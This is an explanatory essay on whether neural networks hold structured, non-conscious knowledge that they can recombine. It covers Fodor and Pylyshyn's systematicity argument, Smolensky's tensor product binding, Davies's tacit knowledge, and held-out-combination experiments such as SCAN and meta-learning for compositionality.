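# Non-conscious structured knowledge and recombination in neural networks

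## What would it mean for a neural network to hold knowledge it can recombine?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts those numbers, example by example, until the program's outputs come close to the desired ones. Programmers choose the design and the training data. A trained network can produce grammatical English and name the capital of France, even though programmers did not write in the rules of grammar or the fact about Paris. It can often also correctly handle combinations of familiar things that its training data never contained, such as an ordinary object in an odd colour.

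A network could handle a new combination of a familiar object and a familiar colour in broadly two ways. It might represent the object and the colour separately and combine them for each new case. Or it might store a very large number of particular examples and rely on resemblance to the nearest ones. Its outputs alone may not show which it does. Interpretability research, the study of the internal workings of trained networks, tries to find out which description fits a given network on a given task. The answer also bears on an older dispute about whether this kind of ability needs symbols.

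### From a sentence to a prediction

The best-known neural networks are large language models. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a good model should give "are" a high probability and "is" a low one, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

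The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The fragment has about five. It then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) puts the usual number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. The two main components of each layer are attention, which moves information from one token position to another, and a small feedforward network, which then processes each position separately.

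Attention is at bottom a weighted sum. At the position of "cabinet", the network computes a score for each token up to and including that one, converts the scores into positive proportions that add up to 1, and mixes the tokens' vectors accordingly:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, summing over every position j up to i

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, αᵢⱼ is the proportion it receives, and aᵢ is the result for position i. In the full version, learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The score is the dot product of the current token's query and the other token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each, and the weighted sum uses the values in place of the xⱼ. If "keys" receives a proportion of 0.8, most of what attention brings to the position of "cabinet" comes from "keys", and that can include the fact that the subject is plural.

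Both components add their results to the vector at a position rather than overwriting it, producing a running total that researchers call the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes this stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the current token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector at "cabinet" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, ideally with "are" near the top.

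Two sorts of number figure in this account. Weights are the entries in the matrices. Training fixes them, and they stay the same whether the input concerns keys or chickens. The model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion such trained numbers. Activations are the numbers that the network computes for one input, including everything in the residual stream. (The attention proportions often go by the name of "attention weights", which is unfortunate, since the network computes them anew for each input and they are therefore activations.)

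A network that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" has something in its weights that produces this answer, even while it is processing a sentence about cabinets. A representation of Paris appears in the activations only when an input produces it. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, draws a similar distinction for the human mind. The visual system's disposition to move from patterns of contrast and edges to shapes encodes assumptions about the world implicitly, in the processing itself. Knowledge in weights is also dispositional. A researcher who finds "plural" in the activations at "cabinet" has found a representation on one input. Knowledge of English agreement would be the standing disposition to form such a representation, and to act on it, for plural subjects generally.

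### Eight pictures out of nine

Recombination is easier to think about with a small example. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) uses pictures of single objects that vary in colour (red, blue, green) and shape (square, circle, triangle), which gives nine combinations. Suppose a network is trained to name both the colour and the shape, using every combination except the green triangle.

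A lookup table with eight entries, each pairing a whole picture with a whole answer, would pass every test on the training pictures. It has no entry for a green triangle. It could use the most similar entry, but the closest ones are the green square, the green circle, the red triangle and the blue triangle, and each gets half of the answer wrong. The answers for the green square and the green circle both contain the word "green", but nothing in the table connects the two entries.

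Now suppose that the system gives each picture a code of six digits, three for colour and three for shape:

| | square | circle | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 100 100 | 100 010 | 100 001 |
| blue | 010 100 | 010 010 | 010 001 |
| green | 001 100 | 001 010 | absent from training |

One readout uses only the first three digits to identify the colour, and another uses only the last three to identify the shape. The eight training pictures are enough for both readouts, because they include green squares and circles as well as red and blue triangles. A green triangle gets the code 001 001. The full code is new, but each half appeared in training, so both readouts give the right answer.

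The parts need not sit in separate slots. In the more general version, which Uselis and colleagues call linearly factored, the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape, and each may involve every number in the list. The missing case then follows from the others by arithmetic:

green triangle = green circle + red triangle − red circle

The circle and the red cancel, leaving green plus triangle. Uselis and colleagues proved that if a network's representations have this form, and the part vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per colour and per shape are enough to train a linear classifier that gets all the unseen ones right. In the three-by-three grid, six pictures would suffice. The advantage grows quickly with size, since ten attributes with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations but only a hundred parts.

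The example assumes that the network will compute the code 001 001 from the raw pixels of a green triangle, but it can succeed on the training pictures without learning to do so. When Uselis and colleagues trained image networks from scratch on grids of this size, with two combinations per value, accuracy on the trained combinations was near 100%. Accuracy at recognising the digit fell by around 78% on unseen combinations of colour and handwritten digit.

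A network can also sit somewhere between the table and the code. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed kernel models, which are simplified mathematical stand-ins for neural networks, and gave them inputs already divided into parts. For a pair that occurred in training, the response takes the form

f = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₁₂(colour, shape)

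where the last term is a value for that particular pair. For the green triangle, training supplied no such term, and only the first two remain. Say the task is to add hidden numbers, 2 for green and 3 for triangle. If the pair terms absorbed some of the totals during training, the values for the parts come out slightly wrong, and the model might answer 4.4 where it should answer 5. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak, and they found it in deep networks too. A tidy input code is therefore no guarantee of success. Some tasks lie beyond these kernel models altogether: they cannot infer that A matches C from the facts that A matches B and B matches C, because whether two items match is not a sum of one value for each.

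Structured knowledge is knowledge held in parts that can vary independently, each with its own causal effect on behaviour. In the toy case, replacing the colour part changes the colour in the answer and nothing else. Recombination is the correct use of familiar parts in a combination absent from training. When tested, this ability is called compositional generalisation. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) defines it strictly, requiring that the training and test data share no combination of the relevant factors. By that definition, a small blue cube is a fair test only if the training data contain no small blue cubes.

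Memorisation means storing answers to particular training examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones, as in the lookup table. Explicit symbolic representation, by contrast, uses discrete symbols and rules that a system stores and consults, as a conventional program does. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of Cyc, a system that invokes hand-built rules as it runs. A network could have a structured code like the colour-and-shape one without containing any rule about green things.

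### Senses of "non-conscious"

Knowledge in a network might be non-conscious for any of three separate reasons: nobody can read it off as rules, the network cannot report it, or no experience accompanies it.

The weights of a trained network are a very long list of numbers, and a rule such as "plural subjects take plural verbs" isn't written anywhere in it. Budding adopts the philosopher Martin Davies's term "tacit knowledge" for a rule that is not written down in a system but describes a real causal structure guiding its behaviour. An outside observer has to interpret the system to find such a rule. That is true of nearly any trained network and concerns only the observer's access to the knowledge, so we can't infer from it what the network itself can do with that knowledge.

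Reportability concerns what the system itself can access. People often act on knowledge they cannot state. Shea describes experiments in which people predicted when water would spill from a tipping glass. Those who reasoned about the problem usually got it wrong, while those who imagined tipping the glass got it right. Speakers also follow grammatical rules they could not put into words. For a network, the question is whether information that shapes its outputs is also available when it answers questions about itself and when it reasons deliberately, step by step. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's reports with the effects of altering its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes tests of this kind. Knowledge is "non-conscious" in this functional sense when the network uses it but cannot report it or use it deliberately.

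Whether a network experiences anything is a separate question, that of phenomenal consciousness. Testing what a network can report does not answer it, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes no position on it. Calling knowledge "conscious" or "non-conscious" in the functional sense does not imply that the network has experiences or that it lacks them.

Some accounts tie recombination to consciousness. Shea defines concepts as "the recombinable components of conscious, deliberate thought", and the study of Claude likewise counts the ability to combine with other contents in new ways among the marks of consciously accessible information. If the two always went together, there would be no non-conscious knowledge that a system can recombine. Shea's own examples suggest that they need not. Rodents have place cells, each active when the animal is at a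 particular spot, and links between the cells reflect which spots are close together. The brain can run through possible routes on this map and pick the shortest, and Shea says this computation happens inside a subsystem, without reasoning by the animal as a whole. Whether neural networks can also recombine knowledge non-consciously is an empirical question.

### What researchers would have to show

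To show that a network holds knowledge it can recombine, researchers must establish that the structure exists, that the network uses it, and that this use explains the network's success on new combinations. Philosophers and neuroscientists have worked out much of what the first two claims involve. *Use and usability* (Baker and colleagues, 2026) sorts accounts of neural representation by whether they require that activity carries information, that the information is in a usable format, or that later processing does use it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations must bear information about a property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. The third criterion concerns misrepresentation, which is meant to explain why a system fails.

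Evidence that a network contains information is not enough to show that the information is structured. Researchers can test whether information is present with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from activations. Uselis and colleagues studied networks trained on a moderate share of the possible combinations. Probes recovered the attributes with 100% accuracy, but the networks themselves were only 60–80% accurate on unseen combinations. The networks encoded colour, for example, but not yet in a way that stayed the same across shapes.

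A network may hold information that it does not use. Budding discusses an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly because every horse picture in its data carried a watermark. Even if a probe had found the outline of a horse in the classifier's activations, the label would not have depended on it. Researchers can test whether a network uses information through a causal intervention, in which they change an activation and see whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. In the toy network, a researcher could replace the colour digits 001 with 100 while the network processes a green circle. If the network uses those digits to determine the colour in its answer, the answer becomes "red circle". Budding points out that the range of pictures affected by such a change distinguishes shared structure from memorised pairs, even when the two systems behaved identically beforehand.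 Altering the mechanism that handles green should affect every green picture, whereas altering one entry in a lookup table affects one picture.

The hardest thing to establish is that the network uses these parts to handle new combinations. A network might have a colour part, use it on familiar pictures, and get the green triangle right for some other reason, perhaps because green triangles were in the training data, which is hard to rule out when the data was scraped from the web. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved that under standard training, linear readouts can handle every combination correctly, and give the same judgements whichever permitted training set they learned from, only if the code is a sum of parts, with the directions for different attributes at right angles. The proof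 assumes idealised conditions. In existing image models such as CLIP and DINO, they found this structure only partly present, though models with more of it did better on unseen combinations. That correlation is encouraging but could have a common cause, since their earlier experiments showed that more varied training data improves both the structure and the accuracy. Interventions on the new cases themselves would give stronger evidence. If the network is recombining parts, swapping the colour part of a green triangle should change the answer to "red triangle", and disrupting the separation between colour and shape should reduce accuracy more on unseen combinations than on trained ones.

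## Can a network have structure without explicit symbols?

The best-known argument that recombination needs symbols comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Connectionism was the research programme that used neural networks, which were small then, as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared connectionist models with what they called Classical models, which work on the same principles as a conventional computer. Their subject was the human mind, but the reasoning carries over to any system that recombines familiar parts.

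Classical and connectionist models both contain representations. In a Classical model, complex representations also have parts, or constituents, and the model's operations respond to how those parts are arranged. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a machine that writes expressions on a tape and, whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, writes P. The same rule produces A from A&B and C from C&D, and it works for expressions the machine has never processed. In the contrasting network, a node labeled "A&B" excites a node labeled "A". The node itself has no parts, even though its label does, and getting from C&D to C requires a separate connection.

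The argument then runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same constituents in different arrangements.
3. A network without such constituents leaves systematicity unexplained. A network with them merely implements a symbol system, as transistors implement a word processor, and so offers no rival theory of the mind.

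Two decades later McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, was still putting the same dilemma to connectionists.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument does not depend on anyone being able to understand infinitely many sentences. They compare real speakers with someone who has memorised a phrase book, who might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. The argument also does not depend on written rules, because a Classical machine can have its whole program wired in, and only the symbols it operates on must be explicit. Showing that a network's weights contain no rules therefore does not refute the argument.

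### How well the steps hold up

Systematicity is hard to deny for simple sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn also expected it in animals. An animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should, in their view, be able to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. People's reasoning is less systematic. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) points out that what people know about the world distorts their judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. But someone can reason badly about a thought and still be able to think it, so a modest version of the first step still holds.

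Constituents do not fully explain systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn derive the systematic sentences from a small grammar in which "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and any noun phrase can stand on either side of "loves". A programmer could just as easily write a grammar that allows "John" only as a subject. That system would have symbols and constituents, but it could not produce "the girl loves John". The explanation must therefore also assume that the grammar puts "John" and "the girl" in the same category. A connectionist could make a similar assumption about what a network learns in training, though in 1988 this was a weak reply. Griffiths and colleagues note that training on perfectly systematic data has often failed to make networks generalise systematically.

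The last step depends on whether a network can represent who does what to whom without copying a conventional computer. One proposal at the time was to have a unit for each pairing, such as "John-subject" or "Mary-object". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that "John-subject" and "John-object" share only the spelling of their labels, so the proposal doesn't explain why a system with one should have the other. They also pointed out that "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Finer units, such as one for being the one who loves Mary, would distinguish the two sentences, but the network would then need about as many units as there are sentences. They concluded that nobody had shown a better way.

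### Smolensky's reply

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set out to show how. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a general recipe for turning structures such as sentences into vectors. Vectors with two entries are enough to see how it works. Let

cats = (2, 1), dogs = (1, 3), chase = (1, 1)

The obvious way to represent a sentence is to add up its words:

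cats + chase + dogs = (4, 5)

dogs + chase + cats = (4, 5)

The two sentences get the same code, because addition ignores order. Any system that works from this code alone must treat them alike.

Smolensky's recipe separates fillers from roles. A filler is an element of the structure, such as cats, and a role is the position it occupies, such as subject. Roles get vectors too:

subject = (1, 1), object = (1, −1)

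To bind a filler f to a role r, the recipe multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r. The result is their tensor product, f ⊗ r. It is a grid of numbers whose entry in row i and column j is

(f ⊗ r)ᵢⱼ = fᵢ rⱼ

The code for the whole structure is the sum of its bindings, Σ f ⊗ r. The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out for now. In the table, a slash separates the two rows of each grid.

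| | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| filler ⊗ subject | (2, 2 / 1, 1) | (1, 1 / 3, 3) |
| filler ⊗ object | (1, −1 / 3, −3) | (2, −2 / 1, −1) |
| sum | (3, 1 / 4, −2) | (3, −1 / 4, 2) |

The codes now differ. To find the subject, the network reverses the binding: it multiplies each row of the grid by the subject vector, entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by 2, which is the dot product of the subject vector with itself. For "cats chase dogs" this gives

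(3×1 + 1×1, 4×1 − 2×1) ÷ 2 = (4, 2) ÷ 2 = (2, 1) = cats

and for "dogs chase cats" it gives

(3×1 − 1×1, 4×1 + 2×1) ÷ 2 = (2, 6) ÷ 2 = (1, 3) = dogs

The object drops out because the two role vectors are at right angles, so their dot product, 1×1 + 1×(−1), is 0. Roles that are linearly independent but not at right angles also work, with a slightly different vector for unbinding. The whole procedure uses only multiplication and addition, which networks already do.

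Role vectors with two entries allow only two independent roles. Suppose we also give the verb a role, with the vector (1, 0), and add its binding to the sum for "cats chase dogs". Unbinding the subject now gives (2.5, 1.5), because the result includes half of "chase". The nearest word is still "cats", so a network that picks the nearest word would get this one right, but the errors would grow with more roles. Smolensky describes extraction as exact while the structure stays within the network's capacity, and gradually less accurate beyond it. Adding a third entry to the role vectors would remove the error in this example.

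The method also answers the two objections to units like "John-subject". The vector for cats is a factor in both cats ⊗ subject and cats ⊗ object, so a network that can represent one has what it needs to represent the other. Sentences with two clauses need an extra step. If John and Bill are both bound to a single agent role, unbinding that role returns John + Bill, which again doesn't show who loved whom. Smolensky's scheme keeps the pairs separate by letting the network bind a whole clause to a further role, such as "first clause". Each further binding makes the representation larger. A product of two vectors with ten entries each has a hundred numbers, and a third such vector makes it a thousand.

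### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, rejected the solution, arguing that constituents that do not actually occur cannot cause anything and so cannot explain why thought is systematic. When someone writes "cats chase dogs", the word "cats" is physically on the page. In the tensor code for that sentence, the network has only the numbers 3, 1, 4 and −2. The binding cats ⊗ subject, with entries 2, 2, 1 and 1, is a step in a mathematician's description of the network's state and does not occur in the state itself.

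But a process can depend on the parts of a code without first extracting them. Reversing the sign of the second column in the grid for "cats chase dogs", (3, 1 / 4, −2), gives (3, −1 / 4, 2), the code for "dogs chase cats". The same operation swaps subject and object for any two fillers, because it turns the subject vector into the object vector and vice versa. One fixed set of weights can therefore carry out an operation defined by the structure of the sentence, as the Classical rule about P&Q does, without producing a separate code for "cats".

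Each part also has its own causal effect. Adding (dogs − cats) ⊗ subject to the code for "cats chase dogs" gives (2, 0 / 6, 0). Unbinding then gives dogs as the subject and still gives dogs as the object. If later layers read the code by unbinding, this addition changes only the subject they recover.

The grid of numbers 3, 1, 4 and −2 can be written as a sum of other grids in infinitely many ways, and arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer the split into cats-as-subject and dogs-as-object. The reason to prefer one split is that the network's later processing responds to its parts. The objection therefore shows that a neat decomposition on paper is not enough, and answering it requires experiments on particular networks.

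Fodor and Pylyshyn also cannot easily insist that parts have separate locations, because they allow that a computer may scatter a symbol across its memory and that a constituent need not take up less space than the expression it belongs to. This helps Smolensky's case, but it also lets a Classical theorist claim that tensor products are another way of storing symbols.

Hadley also describes the argument as resting on a principle of nomological necessity: systematicity must follow as a matter of law from the kind of system, not just happen to occur in some networks. Hadley doubts that any existing connectionist system would meet this standard better than Smolensky's. The symbolic grammar in which John can only be a subject would fail it too, which suggests that the standard is too strict to separate the two sides. According to *On being systematically connectionist*, no major defender of the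 Classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had a non-Classical explanation, and Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, was still arguing that Smolensky's solution did not work.

### What the network does with the code

Fodor and Pylyshyn required both a structured code and processing that responds to its structure. A network could represent sentences as tensor products and still have learned each answer separately, for example that the answer for (3, 1 / 4, −2) is "cats".

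Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific computation. A computational step is content-specific if it is correct only because of the particular contents it connects. Someone who infers "Fido barks" directly from "Fido is a dog" relies on a fact about dogs, so the same step wouldn't tell them what parrots do. A non-content-specific step works the same way whatever the contents. For example, "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" together imply "Abe flies", and the inference would be equally valid with robins. The step doesn't need algebraic variables, because it can operate directly on representations of sparrows or robins.

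Content-specific steps are fast, but the system has to learn them one at a time. General procedures extend to new contents immediately, but the system must search its many representations for the ones to apply them to, which can take a lot of computation.

Shea thought that most steps in ordinary deep networks were content-specific. In an image classifier, for example, a layer seems to map one pattern of edges to one shape and another pattern to another shape. This claim is about patterns of activation that represent something; at the level of single units, every step is the same arithmetic. Transformers looked like a partial exception even in 2021, since some of their components attend to whichever word is the object of a sentence, or track which expressions refer to the same thing. Griffiths and colleagues compare the design of attention to the way a conventional computer looks up an address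 in memory.

Recombination does not always need a fully general procedure. In the colour-and-shape code, the readout that turns 001 into "green" is specific to green, but it works for any shape, which is enough to handle a green triangle. Swapping the subject and object of a sentence about unfamiliar animals requires a procedure that works regardless of which animals are named. A network might be able to do one of these but not the other.

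### Davies's middle position

Rules raise a problem parallel to the one about symbols. Tacit knowledge of a rule, an idea Budding takes from Martin Davies, requires more than behaviour that conforms to the rule, but less than storing the rule and consulting it. The same behaviour can easily conform to more than one rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs conforms to a rule about pointy and floppy ears, but it may conform equally well to a rule about slitted and round pupils. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this difficulty against Noam Chomsky's account of grammar. If many sets of rules fit what speakers do, and speakers can state none of them, it is unclear what could make one set the right one.

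Davies looks for the answer in causes inside the system. Budding explains Davies's three conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

- Semantic description: the network's inputs and outputs represent something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- Causal systematicity: where several input–output pairs share a pattern of meaning, a single internal mechanism produces all of them. Every prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location should go through the same mechanism, whatever its wording.
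- Syntactic structure: inputs that belong together share some property that sends them to that mechanism. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical form of the representation and has nothing to do with grammar.

A network that had memorised each prompt separately would fail the second condition.

Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge. In such networks, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the coffee inputs share no property, nothing guides them to a common mechanism, so the network lacks causal systematicity.

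Budding replies that the patterns don't need to be identical. In a language model, similar inputs have vectors that are close together, and this may be enough for the same process to handle them. This is plausible, but closeness alone proves little. A system that looks up the most similar stored example also treats similar inputs alike, and the conditions should exclude such a system. On the other hand, Budding may concede more than necessary. A standard transformer gives a token the same starting vector wherever it occurs, so repeated words share something at the input even by Davies's strict standard, though paraphrases generally do not.

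The argument depends mostly on causal systematicity, which Budding supports with a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They changed a small part of a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model also gave the new location in response to paraphrased prompts that the edit had not targeted. When the edit placed the tower in Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to it. Unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. This is roughly what one would expect if a shared mechanism served all the Eiffel Tower prompts. But some edits did not carry over to related prompts, and others changed facts they should not have affected. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the original method had found where the fact was stored. Budding calls the evidence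 preliminary, which seems right. It supports a common cause for these answers better than it supports any particular account of where that cause is.

Some philosophers object that none of this is knowledge. On a traditional view, knowing that Paris is the capital of France means having a justified true belief, and a belief requires concepts such as *capital*. A belief can also be used in many kinds of reasoning, whereas a speaker's tacit grasp of grammar does little except help to form and understand sentences. Budding sets the question aside and keeps the term "knowledge" for its role in causal explanation. The choice of word doesn't affect predictions about what an intervention will do, but "knowledge" is too strong a word for information that affects only one kind of output. The Brandenburg Gate example is slight evidence of wider use, since the edited location influenced a description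 of a walk as well as answers about where the tower is.

### What remains of symbols

The other half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma is still unresolved, because a network with all this structure may simply implement a symbol system. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, the core claim of models like Smolensky's is that a network can have combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to that syntax. Fodor and Pylyshyn define a Classical model by the same two commitments.

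Smolensky still rejected the label. A network that merely implemented a symbolic program might be faster and better at surviving damage, he argued, but it would be just as brittle as the program. He wanted the processing of a sentence to satisfy many soft constraints at once, with symbolic rules describing the result only approximately. Flexible behaviour is not enough to show that a network works this way, because strict rules running on noisy hardware can also produce it, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had already pointed out. A better test is whether the symbolic description fits the network's internal states exactly. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), which reports tensor product structure in a wide range of trained networks, concludes that the fit is only approximate. It is close enough that symbols belong in the explanation, but too loose for the networks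 to count as implementing a symbol system. A physical computer is also only approximately a symbol system, but its hardware errors are rare and unrelated to what the symbols mean. If a network's departures from the rules depend on meaning, a purely symbolic theory will miss them.

Griffiths and colleagues instead place symbols and networks at different levels of explanation, following the vision scientist David Marr. One can explain bird flight by the principles of lift, or by feathers and muscles. Similarly, they argue, grammar and logic describe the problem that a mind or a network has to solve, while a neural network model describes how it reaches an approximate solution. They reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn that systems without built-in symbols can now do much of what was thought to require symbols, so the behaviour is no longer evidence for symbols in the mechanism. This weakens the claim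 that constituents are the only available explanation, but it does not show that the networks lack constituents. Griffiths and colleagues accept that closer study might find the networks implementing symbolic systems after all. They also stress that these networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, all products of symbolic systems.

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, argues that both symbolic and distributed processing occur inside the network. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), shows how one mechanism can support both. Its value rises gradually from 0.50 to 0.73 between x = 0 and x = 1, but stays very close to 1 between x = 8 and x = 9, like a switch that is on. Boleda calls behaviour near-discrete when a small part of a network is causally involved in handling a single, interpretable piece of linguistic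 information. In one older translation model, changing a single neuron's activation at the word "supported" changed the French verb from past to present tense. Language seems to require both kinds of processing, since the choice between "is" and "are" is usually clear-cut, while the difference between "fast" and "swift" is more gradual.

A switch for tense is not yet a constituent in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, though. The neuron's value indicates "past", but only its place in the vector for "supported" ties that tense to that verb. A network can have many such switches and still attach properties to the wrong words.

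## Do trained networks recombine what they have learned?

Smolensky's vectors show that a network could represent the parts of a sentence and rearrange them, but not that training produces such networks. The simplest experiments test only behaviour. Researchers leave some combinations of familiar parts out of the training data, then count how many of those combinations the trained network gets right.

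### Withholding a combination

The logic of these tests predates the networks being tested. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy language, devised by the philosopher Gareth Evans, whose ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and how to combine them, while another has learned each of the hundred sentences separately. Both behave identically on those sentences. To tell the speakers apart, Evans proposed introducing a new name, z, in the single sentence "z is F", and then checking whether each speaker understands "z is G". The first speaker will, but the second won't, because they know only the sentences they have learned individually.

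A held-out-combination test applies this idea to a network. The experimenter lists the parts, withholds some combinations of them from the training data, makes sure every part still appears there, and scores the network only on the withheld combinations.

Machine learning researchers usually shuffle all the examples and set some aside for testing, perhaps a fifth. In a large collection of pictures of coloured shapes, this leaves plenty of green triangles in the training data, so the test measures whether the network recognises another green triangle. If every example is a different combination, a random split does test the network on new combinations, but most of them will closely resemble something in the training data.

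### "Jump" and "turn left"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) measured how much the choice of split between training and test data matters. They built SCAN, a miniature language of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. A network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. They tried 180 variants of the recurrent network, a design that reads a sentence one word at a time and was standard before the transformer.

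When the commands were split at random, with 80% used for training, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. With only 4% used for training, accuracy was still about 93%. The test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", for example, did not occur in training, but both halves occurred in many other commands. The network had to join two familiar halves, which is a very undemanding kind of recombination. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) attributes such success to fuzzy generalisation from similar cases.

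Lake and Baroni then withheld longer commands with "jump" from the training data and tested networks on them. The training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, together with every command for the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". Anyone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" should understand "jump twice", but the best network got 1.2% of the withheld commands right.

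The same procedure with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%. The action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so training had included LTURN among other actions, but JUMP only on its own. This difference between the two splits cannot be seen from the input words alone.

One fair objection is that the training data gave the network no evidence that "jump" was the same kind of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni therefore added some longer "jump" commands to the training data and tested the network on others. Accuracy reached 38.3% with eight different added commands, 77.8% with sixteen and 88.4% with thirty-two. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would need very few examples of "jump" to apply the rule to that verb. The gradual improvement suggests that the network instead has to relearn much of the pattern for each new verb.

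In a typical run of the "turn left" experiment, the network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". These errors show that the network had not grasped how "and" works, although a score of 90% alone would have suggested that it had, with occasional lapses.

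Longer outputs were also difficult. After training on commands that required up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8% right on commands that required 24 to 48 actions.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) showed in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalisation it was meant to test. They reversed the task, so that a network had to recover the command from the actions, and networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version. A good score on one artificial language is therefore weak evidence of a general ability. The failures on "jump" are easier to interpret because the task was so simple.

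### Practice at recombining

Six years later, the same two researchers largely solved the "jump" problem with a standard transformer (Lake and Baroni, 2023, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*). They changed the training and added no symbolic machinery. In meta-learning, a network trains on a long series of small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, used 100,000 of these tasks, called episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar, 14 worked examples and 10 new instructions.

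In one grammar, "dax" stands for a red circle and "lug" for a blue one. "Fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. These words mean other things in the next episode, so memorising that "dax" is red is useless, and the network has to work out each word's meaning from the examples in each episode.

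After training, Lake and Baroni fixed the weights and tested the network on a grammar they had kept out of the training episodes. They gave the same task to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the instructions correctly. The network averaged 82.4% when the researchers sampled from its range of answers. Lake and Baroni had deliberately included errors in the training answers at about the human rate, which makes the similar scores less impressive. It is more telling that the network from the best of ten training runs got everything right when it gave its most probable answer.

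The training episodes for SCAN shuffled the meanings of the words. The error rate on the "jump" test fell to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training. On the new words and word combinations in COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%.

The architecture, then, was not what had stopped earlier networks. But after the new training, the error rate was still 100% on SCAN's longer outputs and on three kinds of unfamiliar sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the question does not resemble the examples given with it. The network became very good at the one kind of recombination it had practised. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that systematicity was supposed to follow from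 the nature of the system, and here it depends on the training. That is true, though people also get years of practice.

Large language models do not normally get this special training. Russin and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on text works as a form of meta-learning, which could explain why the models often recombine well anyway.

### What the training data must cover

More recent experiments vary the training data systematically. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) uses artificial tasks, each a mathematical function that adds together several modules from a fixed set. The network receives input numbers and a description of the task, and must compute the function's output. The number of possible tasks grows very fast, from 560 when three modules are chosen from 16 to 906,192 when six are chosen from 32.

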